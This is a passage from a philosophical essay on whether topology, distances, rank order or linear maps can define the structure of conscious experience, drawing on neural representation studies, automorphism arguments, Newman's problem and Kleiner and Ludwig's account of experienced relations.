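Others combine topology with additional structure. Lee-Youngzie, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness*, describe the layout of an experience by part–whole relations and attach separate measures of quality, such as similarity ratings, to each part. They do this with a sheaf, which assigns data to parts and specifies how the data on different parts must fit together. Moyal, Fekete and Edelman (2019), in *Dynamical Emergence Theory (DET)*, define the structure of experience by both the topology and the geometry of a system's dynamics. *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* distinguishes the continuity of colours, which topology captures, from their mixture, which needs lines, and their difference, which needs distances.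 A structuralist who uses topology alone therefore goes further than most people who have applied topology to experience.

### From distances to neighbours

The best empirical evidence for ignoring distances comes from neuroscience. In *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024) asked how much of a dissimilarity matrix one can discard and still recognise the brain area or network layer it came from. They give two reasons why large distances carry little information. First, once a brain area's responses distinguish two stimuli perfectly, moving those responses further apart does not improve discrimination. Second, two things can be in the same place in only one way but far apart in many, just as related items in a storage room have to share a shelf while unrelated ones can go anywhere else. Very small distances are unreliable because measurement noise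 can easily produce them.

Lin and Kriegeskorte therefore flatten both ends of the scale. They choose a lower threshold l and an upper threshold u, and replace each distance d by

- 0 if d ≤ l
- (d − l)/(u − l) if l < d < u
- 1 if d ≥ u

With l at zero and u at the largest distance, nothing changes except the unit. As the two thresholds approach each other, the result approaches a table of zeros and ones, which is a graph that links neighbours and leaves other pairs unlinked. The original four qualities show the range:

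| Thresholds | PQ | PR | QR | RS | QS | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l = 0, u = 4.24 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 1 |
| l = 1.5, u = 3.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |
| l and u both close to 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In their tests, Lin and Kriegeskorte first replace the distances with their ranks and set the thresholds as percentiles, so that two systems with different units can be compared.

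They also propose a second table, giving the length of the shortest path through the graph between each pair of stimuli. To show what it adds, they imagine 40 stimuli arranged in a figure of eight, and a second arrangement in which the two strands pass very close to each other at the middle without meeting. The distance matrices are almost the same, but the shortest paths differ for many pairs because paths in the first figure can cut through the crossing.

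### Recognising brain areas and network layers

The brain data came from 24 people who looked at 62 pictures of faces, objects and places during functional MRI. Lin and Kriegeskorte analysed eight visual areas, from V1 to the front of the temporal lobe. They compared each person's matrix for each area with the average matrix of every area in the other 23 people, and guessed that it came from the area with the closest average. They sampled ten pairs of thresholds from each of five zones of the family, including one near the full distance matrix ("geometry-sensitive") and one near the all-or-nothing graphs ("topology-sensitive").

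The geometry-sensitive and topology-sensitive zones did about equally well (p = 0.43 for the difference). The best single setting had l at the 40th percentile and u at the 65th, so only a quarter of the pairs kept any gradation, although other settings came close. The worst zone was the one with two low thresholds, where the table records little besides which stimuli are very close neighbours. It did worse than either of the first two zones (p = 0.005 for each). This result is a little awkward for topology, because in a continuous space topology depends only on arbitrarily small neighbourhoods.

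For the second test, Lin and Kriegeskorte trained ten copies of a nine-layer image classifier from different random seeds, showed them the same 62 images, and tried to recognise each layer of one copy from the averages of the other nine. They also added random noise to the distances. With little or no noise, the geometry-sensitive and topology-sensitive zones again did not differ significantly, but when the standard deviation of the noise reached 0.2, the geometry-sensitive tables did better. If topology discarded mostly noise, we would expect the topology-sensitive tables to do better instead.

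Lin and Kriegeskorte's topological tables matched ordinary representational similarity analysis but did not beat it, and they do not recommend replacing distances with topology in general. They also note that topology would miss uneven spacing within a representation. For example, lines tilted at every angle form a circle in the brain's representation, but the brain may spread out the angles near vertical and horizontal and crowd the others together.

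The information left in the tables was not purely topological, although a defender of topology could point out that the tables did just as well after losing most of their information about distance. The 62 images are isolated points, so every area's representation has the same topology, even if someone shuffles the images. A criterion that ignored all continuous deformations would therefore identify the right area only by chance, one time in eight. Any accuracy above that came from which pairs of images were closer than others, which a continuous deformation can change. Because the method starts from ranks, two areas with the same rank order of distances always yield the same tables, but two areas with the same topology may not. The tests therefore support a criterion looser than the full rank order but much stricter than topological equivalence.

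The reasons for flattening large distances do not easily apply to experience either. People can perfectly distinguish red from both purple and green, but red still looks more like purple than like green.

### Loops and holes

A loop may appear at one threshold but not at another, so persistent homology, a technique from computational topology, tries all of them. It starts with separate points and gradually raises the threshold, linking two points when the distance between them falls within it and filling in a triangle when all three of its sides are present. It records the threshold at which each loop appears and the threshold at which triangles fill it. Loops that last over a long range of thresholds probably reflect the shape of the space, and short-lived ones may be accidents of sampling.

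Eight hues evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1 form a loop when the threshold for linking hues reaches 0.77, the distance between neighbours. The loop disappears at 1.85, when three linked hues first form a triangle around the centre. If we cut the circle between two hues and straighten it out, no loop appears at any threshold.

Lin and Kriegeskorte describe two shapes that researchers have found with topological methods of this kind. In one analysis, activity in V1 formed a sphere, with the tilt of lines and the fineness of a pattern as its two dimensions. In another, the activity of grid cells, which help animals to navigate, formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The floor that the animals explore is flat and does not wrap around, so the topology of neural activity need not match the topology of what the neurons represent. Anyone who wants to infer the structure of experience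 from neural topology therefore has to explain why a rat's experience of a room does not have the topology of a torus.

### A squeezed hue loop

Suppose that red and green start at opposite sides of the hue circle, at 0° and 180°, with orange at 45°, yellow at 90° and blue at 270°. Now pull each hue straight towards the centre, until a hue at angle t is at distance

r(t) = 1 − 0.95 cos² t

from it. Yellow and blue stay where they are, while red and green move almost all the way in, so the loop has a narrow waist. The distance between red and green falls from 2 to 0.1, and the distance between red and orange falls from 0.77 to 0.49. Red is now about five times closer to green than to orange. But like the ring bent into a kidney shape, the squeezed loop is topologically the same as the original.

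Experience has very likely changed. A tomato stands out among leaves to someone with the original loop, but to someone with the squeezed loop it is nearly the same colour as the leaves and contrasts more with an orange next to it. If contrast between colours seen together is part of what a scene is like, the two people experience the same tomato plant differently.

Notes an octave apart sound alike, and psychologists often draw the pitch scale as a helix that puts each C directly above the C an octave lower. A helix is topologically the same as a straight line, so by the topological criterion, a listener who heard no likeness between one C and the next would have the same structure of pitch experience as a musician.

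A defender might try to bring the similarity back through the definition of a neighbour. *Consciousness as a Product of Evolution* describes a space of experiences in which adjacent points differ by the smallest distinguishable amount. If red and green come that close, they become neighbours, and the loop gains a new connection. But this doesn't capture their similarity when they are still two such steps apart. It also gives up topology, because matching neighbours that are one noticeable step apart amounts to isometry in Rosenthal's quality space.

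Persistent homology can also detect the squeeze, for the same reason. With the eight hues of the squeezed loop, it finds two loops that appear at a threshold of 0.73 and are filled at 0.74. With a hundred hues, it finds one loop for thresholds from 0.07 to 0.1, and then two, which last until about 0.7. These are the halves of the hourglass on either side of the waist. A researcher would probably conclude that the hues form a figure of eight. That is a sensible description of how alike the colours look, but it is derived from the distances and is not the topology of the loop.

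The defender's best reply is that red is still the same quality for the person with the squeezed loop, even though it looks like green to them. Like everyone else, this person finds no hue between red and green, and can move gradually from one to the other only through yellow or blue. One could hold that red is the quality with this place in the order of transitions, and that its apparent similarity to green is a separate fact about how well the subject can compare the two. People's comparisons vary with context and practice, but the absence of a reddish green hardly varies.

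This reply is plausible for hue alone, but it fails for colour as a whole. Hues form a loop only if we leave out grey. Once we include saturation, red can fade into grey and grey can turn into green, so there is a third way from red to green that avoids both yellow and blue. The whole space of colours is a solid without holes. Tones that vary in pitch, loudness and brightness of timbre also form a solid without holes, and a solid ball and a solid box are topologically equivalent. An ontic structuralist who relied on topology alone would have to say that seeing colours and hearing such tones are the same kind of experience. (Topology also lets hues slide around their loop, which matters for whether it can pin down a single hue.)

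Homotopy equivalence is an even looser criterion and would make this worse. *Topological Model of Neural Information Networks* starts from the fact that, under certain conditions, the overlaps between neurons' receptive fields determine the space of stimuli up to homotopy, and proposes to understand qualia in these terms. Homotopy allows a space to shrink as well as bend, so a solid ball has the same homotopy type as a single point. As a criterion for sameness of experience, it would not distinguish someone who saw the full range of colours from someone who only ever saw grey.

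A structuralist can still use topology as a minimum requirement for sameness of structure between continuous quality spaces. If one space of hues is a loop and another is a line, no isometry, similarity transformation or invertible linear map can turn one into the other, so their structures differ by all of these criteria. But a shared topology does not guarantee the same structure, because two spaces can share one and still differ in which colours look alike, as the squeezed loop shows.

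## Whether each criterion can tell one quality from another

Suppose that hues form a perfectly round ring, with red, yellow, green and blue a quarter turn apart. If we turn the ring by 90 degrees, red lands on yellow, yellow lands on green, and every distance stays the same. So even exact isometry, the strictest of the five criteria, can't be used to distinguish red's place in the ring from yellow's. If your ring matches mine, we still can't tell from the match which of your hues corresponds to my red. For an ontic structuralist, the problem arises even within a single person, because if a quality's place in the structure fixes its phenomenal character, red and yellow should look the same.

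### Automorphisms

The quarter turn is an automorphism of the ring. In the general definition from *On Kinds of Indiscernibility in Logic and Metaphysics* (2011), an automorphism is a permutation π of the items such that, for every relation R in the structure,

R(a₁, …, aₖ) ⇔ R(π(a₁), …, π(aₖ))

Under each criterion, the automorphisms of a space are the mappings in that criterion's invariance class that carry the space onto itself. The identity mapping, which moves nothing, is always one of them.

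Lyre (2022), in *Neurophenomenal structuralism*, compares two triangles. Distance doesn't distinguish the corners of an equilateral triangle, because all six permutations of the corners preserve the distances between them and so are automorphisms. If the sides are 3, 4 and 5 metres long, the only automorphism is the one that leaves every corner in place, and each corner can be identified by its distances to the other two.

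Kleiner turns this into the condition that structuralism about a domain is true if and only if the domain's only automorphism maps every quality to itself. Any other automorphism would carry some quality x to a different quality y, and then any structural description of x would also be true of y. He points out that most spaces in the natural sciences fail this condition. For example, shifting or rotating a flat plane doesn't change the distances between its points. Scientists can still use such spaces to describe experience, but they can't also claim that the structure individuates every quality.

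The inverted spectrum, in which one person's colours are swapped relative to another's but the two behave alike, also requires an automorphism. Kleiner notes that without one, the swap would show up in their similarity judgements.

### Structuralists who want less

An epistemic structuralist can accept automorphisms. According to *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, ordinary scientific methods can refer only to classes of qualities that automorphisms carry into one another. On the round ring, one class contains every hue. Kleiner, in *Qualitative Structure, Automorphism Groups and Private Language*, likewise holds that reference to single qualities is not well defined, and that we can refer only to what every automorphism leaves unchanged. He doesn't conclude that single qualities are unreal. The subject still has one experience rather than another, and he thinks a mathematical theory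 could address this by relating individual qualities to physical states before grouping the qualities into classes.

An ontic structuralist has fewer ways to distinguish qualities, because they hold that there is nothing beyond the structure. Lyre accepts that structure determines its items only up to isomorphism, and he treats phenomenal worlds with the same structure as identical. On this view, if your hues and mine each formed a perfectly round ring, there would be no further fact about which of your hues matches my red.

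The remaining case is the difference between red and yellow for one person. *Chasing Individuation* (2016) mentions an attempt to rescue mathematical structuralism with W. V. Quine's distinction between three levels of discernibility. At the weakest level, two things count as distinct if one bears a relation to the other that it does not bear to itself. Red and yellow pass this test, since each lies some distance from the other and no distance from itself. So the ontic structuralist need not say that they look the same. But a complete list of red's relations then fits yellow too, so it does not describe red in particular.

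Oizumi, Lim and Kanai (2026), in *Principal bundle geometry of qualia*, characterise each sense by a group of transformations to which its neural encoding responds in a regular way. For hue the group consists of rotations, and for pitch it consists of shifts along a line. The theory distinguishes seeing hues from hearing pitches by the different structures of these groups. But a rotation can take any hue to any other, so the group alone can't distinguish red from green. Oizumi and colleagues also stress that the symmetry is approximate and belongs to the encoding, and that perceptual spaces themselves are often asymmetric.

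### Why rank order does as well as distance

How many automorphisms each criterion allows follows from the definitions, without any experiments. On a finite set of qualities, rank order allows exactly the same automorphisms as isometry, even though it is a much looser way of comparing two different spaces. Suppose an order-keeping mapping f carried red and orange to a pair that is further apart:

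d(red, orange) < d(f(red), f(orange))

Since f preserves the order of distances, we can apply it to both sides and get

d(f(red), f(orange)) < d(f(f(red)), f(f(orange)))

We can repeat this indefinitely, and the distance grows every time. But a finite set has only finitely many pairs, so the distance can't grow forever. The same argument rules out a pair that moves closer together. Every distance therefore stays the same, so f is an isometry.

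The proof compares pairs that may have no quality in common, so it does not work for triplet comparisons. Reversing the order of the two reds (at 0 and 1) and the two greens (at 10 and 12) swaps 0 with 12 and 1 with 10. All 12 triplet comparisons stay true, even though the reds are 1 apart and the greens are 2 apart. Someone who derives structure only from triplets can't distinguish the reds from the greens here, but someone who uses the full rank order can.

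A criterion that ignores scale also distinguishes qualities as well as isometry does, provided that the space is bounded. Let D be the smallest number that no distance in the space exceeds. If a mapping multiplies every distance by c and carries the space onto itself, the limit becomes cD, but it must still be D because the space is the same. So c is 1, and the mapping is an isometry. This argument fails for an unbounded space. If loudness started at silence and had no upper limit, doubling every loudness would map the scale onto itself and move every sound except silence, while no isometry would move any sound. Human hearing has an upper limit, so the problem does not arise for us.

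The same holds for a bounded solid without gaps in flat space. Order-preserving mappings are similarity transformations there, and they are isometries because the solid is bounded. The three criteria based on distance therefore succeed or fail together at telling one quality from another.

### What linear maps allow

Suppose the hue ring is an ellipse, with red at (2, 0), yellow at (0, 1), green at (−2, 0) and blue at (0, −1). Only four isometries map it onto itself: the one that moves nothing, the half turn, and a reflection in each axis. None of them carries red to yellow. But a linear map can squash the ellipse into a circle, turn the circle by any angle θ and stretch it back:

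(2 cos t, sin t) → (2 cos(t + θ), sin(t + θ))

When θ is 90 degrees, red maps to yellow and yellow maps to green. Every symmetry of the circle gives a symmetry of the ellipse in this way, and vice versa. So under the linear criterion, stretching a symmetrical space does not help distinguish its qualities.

This gives a general test, which starts by rescaling the space so that its colours vary equally in all directions. Statisticians call this whitening. A linear automorphism only permutes the colours, so it can't change how much they vary in any direction. In the whitened space, it must therefore be a rotation, a reflection or a combination of the two. So the linear criterion distinguishes every colour from every other exactly when the whitened space has no isometry except the one that leaves every colour in place.

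Whitening makes every triangle equilateral, including the one with sides of 3, 4 and 5. In the same way, it puts any 50 linearly independent colours at equal distances from each other, so every permutation of them is a linear automorphism. The 50 colours in a layer of 4,096 units are an example, as the theorem of Kornblith and colleagues already implied. For a case small enough to check by hand, place red at (1, 0, 0), orange at (0.9, 0.4, 0) and green at (0, 0, 1). The linear map

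(x, y, z) → (2.25y + z, y, x − 2.25y)

swaps red and green and leaves orange where it is, even though orange is 0.41 from red and 1.40 from green.

With 50 colours in three dimensions, such a swap is usually impossible. If a linear map with a shift leaves four colours in place, and those four don't lie in one plane, it leaves every colour in place. The linear criterion may therefore tell the colours apart in a three-dimensional quality space but not in a neural layer that represents them.

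### What topology allows

On a loop, a rotation carries any hue to any other. In a solid, we can carry any interior colour p to any other interior colour q without moving the surface. If the solid bulges outwards everywhere, each point other than p lies on exactly one straight line from p to some surface point b. We redraw that line so that it starts from q:

(1 − s)p + sb → (1 − s)q + sb, for s from 0 to 1

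The mapping is continuous in both directions and carries p to q. For example, it could map medium grey to a muted red. Such a mapping can also swap a red and a green by continuously rearranging a small region that contains both, while every colour outside that region, including orange, stays fixed.

Topology distinguishes interior colours from those on the surface. It also distinguishes the ends of a line from the points between them, and the crossing of a figure of eight from its other points. But in loops, lines and solids, it never distinguishes every quality from all the others.

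The number of automorphisms, counting the one that moves nothing, shows how far the criteria differ:

| Qualities | Isometry, scale or rank order | Linear | Topology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle with sides 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| P, Q, R and S | 1 | 1 | 24 |
| Eight hues evenly spaced on a circle | 16 | 16 | 40,320 |
| The same hues after stretching one axis | 4 | 16 | 40,320 |
| 50 linearly independent colours, all distances different | 1 | about 3 × 10⁶⁴ | about 3 × 10⁶⁴ |

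### How lopsided colour space has to be

Human colour space has an irregular shape. Lyre points out that we can tell apart more shades of red and green than of yellow and blue, and that red can become more saturated than yellow. *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* adds that blues can look darker than yellows. Kleiner describes the standard CIELAB space as highly uneven and thinks it may lack the symmetries that thought experiments about inverted colours assume.

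One irregularity may not be enough to meet Kleiner's condition. Suppose pure yellow is lighter than medium grey by exactly as much as pure blue is darker. Swapping yellow and blue alone would change their distances from white, but swapping white and black as well would keep the distances the same. The irregularities together have to rule out every such combination of swaps.

The linear criterion also ignores some differences in saturation. A linear map can compensate for red being more saturated than yellow, because the two lie in different directions from grey. It can't compensate for red being more saturated than green if grey lies on the line between them. A linear map that keeps grey in place multiplies all lengths along that line by the same factor, so it can swap red and green only if they are equally far from grey.

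The three distance criteria can tell each colour from every other if the colour space has no exact symmetry. The linear criterion can do so if the colours far outnumber the dimensions and the space is still asymmetric after whitening. The topological criterion can't do so in any ordinary continuous colour space.

But individuation by shape is fragile, because a tiny irregularity is enough to meet the condition. Imagine a nearly round ring with one small, slightly uneven bump at the hue you see when you look at tomatoes. Over a year the bump moves to the hue you see when you look at the sky. The rest of the ring barely changes, and no distance changes enough for you to notice. Yet an isometry between the old ring and the new one has to match bump with bump, so it matches the old look of tomatoes with the new look of the sky. An ontic structuralist must say that all your colours have moved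 a quarter of the way around the ring. They could reply that nearly every rotation matches the two rings almost equally well and that the bump should not count for so much, but then the bump can't individuate the hues.

### Adding relations

The usual reply is that colours have many relations besides similarity to each other. Lyre argues that no sense works in isolation. Very bright light hurts, sugar feels grainy and tastes sweet, and dark objects in the sun feel hotter than light ones. Kleiner suggests that adding valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant a colour is, may remove some of the remaining symmetries.

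Adding a relation can never create an automorphism, because a mapping must then preserve that relation as well as the others. For example, the link between darkness and heat rules out any mapping that swaps white and black, including one that also swaps yellow and blue. It doesn't rule out swapping a red and a green of equal lightness.

Some of the extra relations may lie within colour itself. Aldé (2025), in *Two geometric arguments against similarity structuralism*, argues that similarity cannot account for the unique hues (red, green, yellow and blue) or for the rule by which pure colours combine into composite ones. On a round ring, similarity gives no reason to call red pure and orange a mixture. If we add that distinction and the proportions of each mixture, the ring keeps only the eight symmetries of a square. Even a topological criterion then allows only these eight, because orange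 must be half red and half yellow, which fixes its place on the ring relative to them. Aldé concludes that structuralism is false. A structuralist might instead conclude that similarity is only one of the relations that matter, but would still need something to distinguish red from the other three unique hues.

Full individuation is easy to achieve. If a person ranks 50 colours by pleasantness, without ties, then no automorphism can move any of them, whichever criterion we use for their similarities. The ranking alone individuates the colours, and would do so even if their similarities were scrambled. But if the ranking were the whole structure, 50 sounds ranked in the same way would have the same structure as the 50 colours. So a criterion can satisfy Kleiner's condition and still be far too loose for comparing experiences.

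Under the weaker criteria, links to other senses or emotions help only if something else fixes the qualities at the other end. Suppose that colours on a line from blue to red correspond to sensations of warmth on a line from cold to hot. If topology is the criterion for both, we can stretch both lines in the same way, so that every colour except the two at the ends moves but stays linked to its own degree of warmth. The linear criterion has the same problem. If we add a column for warmth to the table of 50 colours and 4,096 units, the rows are still linearly independent, so some linear map will still swap red and green along with their degrees of warmth.

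Action might tell one quality from another, because reaching for a fruit differs from leaving it alone, whatever either feels like. *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* argues that a pattern of neural activity has ambiguous content until we know how later processes use it. A structure can match by accident, as when the trail of Hilary Putnam's ant in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. So, on the paper's account, the brain must be able to exploit the structure, and the structure must influence behaviour, including similarity reports, in a structure-preserving way. If every colour had its own effect on behaviour, no permutation of the colours would preserve all these effects, even under the linear or topological criterion. But then a colour's effects would individuate it without its relations to other colours, which is closer to functionalism than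 to structuralism.

Lyre anchors the structure in space and time instead. When two touches land on your arm, the nervous system can preserve their separation and order, even though it can't transmit the nature of the force. He thinks this anchoring spreads to colour through overlaps between the senses. This fits structuralism better, because the anchors are themselves relations. But he also says that the senses usually influence each other only weakly, and that we can treat them as independent for most practical purposes. If colour space had an exact symmetry, these weak influences alone would determine which colour is red and which is green. If a person then lost a link between colour and warmth, there might no longer be a fact about which of their colours was red and which was green, even if they noticed no change in any colour.

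## Which relations belong to experience itself

Adding relations to a structure makes it easier to tell qualities apart, but some relations have nothing to do with what an experience is like. For example, listing 50 colours alphabetically by name gives each one a unique position, but that position has no bearing on how the colour looks. A criterion for sameness of structure should preserve the relations that are part of experience and ignore those that come from naming, mathematical modelling or experimental methods.

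### Newman's problem

In 1927 Bertrand Russell claimed that we can know only the structure of the physical world. Max Newman replied a year later that we would then know almost nothing about it. In *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, Kleiner (2024) raises the same objection to claims about the structure of experience. The objection rests on the theorem that any collection C with as many members as a structure W can be given a structure isomorphic to W. Two structures are isomorphic if some one-to-one pairing of their members preserves every relation in both directions.

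To prove this, pair the members of W with those of C in any way you like, call the pairing g, and define a relation on C by

R_C(g(a), g(b)) ⇔ R(a, b)

Mathematically, the order of the numbers 1, 2 and 3 by size is the set of pairs (1, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 3). We can match three experiences, such as seeing red, having a toothache and smelling parmesan, with 1, 2 and 3, and define a relation consisting of the pairs (red, toothache), (red, parmesan) and (toothache, parmesan). The experiences then have exactly the same structure as the numbers, and any of the other five ways of matching them would have worked just as well. So if "these experiences form an order" means only that some such relation exists, we learn from it only that there are three experiences.

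Using a stricter criterion, such as isometry instead of sameness of rank order, does not help, because we can define distances that match exactly. For example, we can pair eight activity patterns in a network with eight hues at random and define the distance between two patterns as the distance between their hues. The patterns are then isometric to the hues, and the match is perfect by all five criteria.

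The solution is to specify the relation itself, not only its form. Kob points out that neuroscientists already do this when they compare similarity among qualities with distance between activity patterns. They do not choose the second relation to fit the first, so a match is informative. But structuralists still have to explain what makes a relation among qualities real.

### Space, time and natural relations

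Lyre adopts the answer Russell himself gave in a letter to Newman. Russell admitted that he had not really meant that we know only structure, because he had always assumed that we perceive some relations in space and time directly. Lyre's example of two touches on the arm fits this, since the touches are separated and ordered in the nervous system by the same kinds of relations as on the skin.

This answers a slightly different question, which is how brain states can represent the world. It is less useful for deciding which relations among colours are part of experience, because the likeness between red and orange is not a relation in space or time. Even for touch, the brain's map of the skin best preserves order and neighbourhood, since it gives far more area to the fingertips than to the back.

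Chalmers faces the problem with phenomenal dimensions, such as a scale from red to green. If every way of assigning numbers between −1 and 1 to experiences counted as a dimension, then any set of experiences no larger than the set of real numbers, including toothaches, could be arranged in three dimensions like the colours in a colour solid. He suggests that the dimensions should correspond to "natural or fundamental aspects of phenomenology". Red–green balance would presumably qualify, but position in the alphabet would not. David Lewis had similarly proposed a restriction to natural properties.

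A structuralist can't make this requirement much more specific. Chalmers notes that naming the dimensions "redness", "blueness" and "brightness" would make it plausible that the description captures the whole experience. But redness is the sort of quality structuralists wanted to explain through relations. If they say only that there are three natural dimensions, they leave open whether the experience is visual or auditory, unless its structure determines which.

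Kleiner's more basic objection is that the appeal to natural relations assumes that experience comes with mathematical relations. He thinks that mathematics is a language for describing experience. The appeal to naturalness also leaves the choice of criterion open. "More alike than" and "twice as different as" both seem natural enough, but we still need to know whether the second is part of experience.

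### A definition based on changes

Kleiner and Ludwig begin with the test that most writers on quality spaces use, at least implicitly: the elements of the structure must be features of experience, and its axioms must hold. This test is too easy to pass. Given a distance d between colours, one can choose any positive function f and define a new distance as

(f(a) + f(b)) · d(a, b)

If f is ½ for every colour except red, and 50 for red, then red is about 50 times as far from every other colour as before, while all other distances stay the same. The result may violate the triangle inequality, but nothing stops us from dropping that axiom. Their own definition adds a requirement that something in experience must behave as the relation does. It has five steps:

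1. Take all the experiences that a subject can have. Each has certain aspects, such as the redness of a chip. Some aspects hold only of other aspects, as when two colours look alike.
2. A variation is a change from one experience to another, together with a mapping v that records which aspect replaces which. Aspects can also appear or vanish.
3. A variation changes an aspect a relative to b₁, …, bₘ if a holds of b₁, …, bₘ before the change but does not hold of v(b₁), …, v(bₘ) afterwards.
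4. A variation preserves a relation R for b₁, …, bₘ if R holds of them before the change and of v(b₁), …, v(bₘ) afterwards.
5. An aspect corresponds to R if every variation that breaks R for some b₁, …, bₘ changes the aspect relative to them, and every variation that preserves R leaves it unchanged.

A structure belongs to experience if its elements are aspects and each of its relations has a corresponding aspect.

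Their first example is a display of three colour chips, with a fixed orange reference, a green chip on the left and a red chip on the right. The green looks less like the orange than the red does, which we can write as green < red. If we swap the green and red chips, the left one is now more like the reference, so the relation no longer holds from left to right, and we no longer experience the left chip as the odd one out. If we instead replace green with blue and red with yellow, the relation still holds and we still experience the left chip as the odd one out. Since the relation and the experience always occur together, the relation belongs to experience.

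Kleiner and Ludwig also check that < is an order. No colour is less like the reference than itself, and if green is less like the reference than red is, then red is not less like it than green is. They assume that the relation is transitive, though this is an empirical question. If it were not transitive, it would still belong to experience, but it would not be an order.

The second example is their topology of the visual field. When a variation replaces a position inside a region with one outside it, the positions no longer all belong to the region, and the felt unity of the region disappears too. Each region therefore has a corresponding aspect of experience, which is its felt unity.

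Alphabetical order presumably fails the test, because no felt feature comes and goes with it. But this depends on what counts as an aspect. If "containing two colours in alphabetical order" counted as one, every made-up relation would pass, and Newman's problem would return. The definition therefore needs something like Chalmers's restriction to natural features, applied to aspects instead of relations. Moving the restriction to aspects is still progress, because people can often tell whether an aspect has changed without knowing any mathematics.

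Kleiner also argues that a relation cannot belong to experience if it gives every quality a unique place by itself, so that its only automorphism is the identity. Every variation would then break the relation and would therefore have to remove the corresponding aspect. But the aspect must be present wherever the relation holds, so a variation from one such case to another keeps it. If this argument worked, it would be awkward for ontic structuralists, because they could individuate colours only through several relations at once.

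A variation can preserve a relation between two colours without being an automorphism of the whole space, as the example of the chips shows, and the argument does not account for this. If there are finitely many colours and no two are equally unlike the reference, then < ranks them all, and its only automorphism is the identity. But the change from green and red to blue and yellow preserves <, and < has a corresponding aspect. So a single relation can individuate all the colours and also belong to experience.

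### Order, degree and neighbourhood

The relation < covers triplet comparisons, which share an anchor. A full rank order also needs an aspect that holds of two separate pairs, as when the contrast between two chips on the left looks greater than the contrast between two chips on the right. We seem to experience this when one contrast is much greater. When a comparison has no answer, as perhaps with red, turquoise and forest green, the relation holds in neither direction. The definition therefore supports a weaker criterion than rank order. A mapping must preserve the comparisons that the subject experiences but may change the rest. If many comparisons between similar colours had no answer, the uniqueness theorem would no longer guarantee that order fixes proportions.

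Degrees of similarity are a harder case. A distance function assigns a number to each pair of elements, and if distances belong to experience, these numbers must also stand for aspects of experience. Kleiner interprets them as experienced degrees of similarity. On this reading, someone who sees a tomato next to an orange experiences a particular amount of contrast between their colours, and would experience the same amount with two other colours that contrast equally.

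However, Kleiner and Ludwig treat the numbers in a distance function as a bare set, and a bare set of degrees records only which pairs have the same degree. To say that one degree is larger than another, or twice as large, we need relations among the degrees, and by their definition each of these relations must have its own aspect. This gives a series of increasingly strong requirements:

| What the subject experiences | What a mapping must preserve |
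|---|---|
| That two differences are equal | Which distances are equal |
| Also, that one difference is larger than another | Rank order |
| Also, that one difference equals two others put together | Distances up to scale |
| Also, one particular difference as a unit | Exact distances |

The third row yields proportions because, over a continuous range of degrees, the only changes that preserve both order and addition are multiplications by a positive number. So a defender of similarity up to scale must claim that we experience differences as adding up. This is plausible for a series of greys, where the step from black to white seems to contain the smaller steps, but less plausible across colour categories, given the evidence that a large colour difference is not just a sum of small ones.

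Exact isometry also requires a unit of distance that we experience. The obvious candidate is the just noticeable difference, but Kleiner objects that we do not experience qualities as being a certain number of steps apart. He argues that much of the structure in existing quality spaces comes from sources other than experience. In Clark's method, the ordering of similarities is largely grounded in experience, but the final scaling step introduces distances, along with infinitely many points that correspond to none of the original qualities. Kleiner can find no reason for this step except mathematical convenience. In Rosenthal's method, the number of steps depends on which stimuli count as next to each other. When Kleiner raised this with him, Rosenthal answered that physical reality has only one such arrangement. Kleiner accepts this answer in theory but doubts that anyone could use it in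 a laboratory.

None of this shows that Kleiner rejects experienced degrees. He does write that phenomenal character "isn't experienced as a metric space", in the same paper in which he reads distances as experienced degrees of similarity. But he also denies that we experience colours as having a partial order, although he and Ludwig show that a partial order belongs to experience. He means that experiences are not presented to us in mathematical form. This applies equally to order and degree, so the remark gives no reason to prefer one to the other. When he speaks of experienced degrees, he explains what a claim about distances would require, but he doesn't argue that the requirement is met.

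Structuralists often assume that similarity between experiences comes in degrees. Fink and colleagues call it uncontroversial that experiences relate to each other "in degrees of similarity and difference", and *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* holds that a shade of red is what it is because of the degree to which it differs from every other shade. This is hard to deny in the everyday sense, but "slightly different" and "very different" may express only a ranking.

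The linear criterion would need another kind of aspect. We may experience a dark red as differing from a lighter red in the same way, and by the same amount, as a dark green differs from a lighter green. If we experienced all such pairs in a continuous space this way, the continuous mappings that preserved these equalities would be exactly the affine ones. But if the subject also compared the sizes of differences in different directions, some affine mappings would not preserve those comparisons.

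Kleiner and Ludwig's argument about neighbourhood depends on the felt unity of a region. A range of hues feels unified only if we see the hues together, as in a sunset that shades from yellow into red. The smoothness of the sunset is a better candidate, since it disappears if we insert a strip of blue. But if colours can differ without our noticing, as Raffman's experiments suggest, a sunset with a tiny jump in hue looks just as smooth, although its hues form two separate pieces. The smoothness we experience is then the absence of a noticeable step, which is not a topological property.

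Of the three kinds of relation, order of likeness therefore has the strongest case for being part of experience, though the order may have gaps. Neighbourhood among hues is closer to discriminability than to topology, and the case for degree depends on evidence from outside the definition.

### Where pointing fails

When two people discuss colours, one can hold up two chips and say "I mean how alike these look". This fixes the relation of likeness without defining it or describing its form, so Newman's problem does not arise between them. But as Wittgenstein observed, pointing at something helps only if the other person already understands what role the new word will play.

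Kleiner argues that we cannot fix relations in this way for non-human systems. Animals have no suitable language, and large language models, in his view, do not use language as we do. A theory meant to apply to them can specify the structure of their experience only in abstract terms, and by Newman's theorem such a specification is empty. His main example is integrated information theory, whose algorithm computes the structure of a system's experience from a physical description of the system. But the theory does not specify which part of the structure is a colour, a sound or a degree of likeness. Chalmers calls this the Rosetta Stone problem. Kleiner concludes that no translation is possible if the claim is only that the system's experience has some relations of this form, because any large enough set of experiences would fit.

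A language model's statement that orange is more like red than like green does not show that any two of its own states bear this relation in experience, because the model could have learned it from what people have written about colours. Kleiner and Ludwig's definition makes the claim that they do more concrete by requiring an aspect that comes and goes with the relation. To check the claim, we would need to know which aspects the system's experiences have and which changes remove them. We can ask people about this, but for other systems we would need a theory that connects aspects to physical states before we could compare structures.

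### Does a match explain anything?

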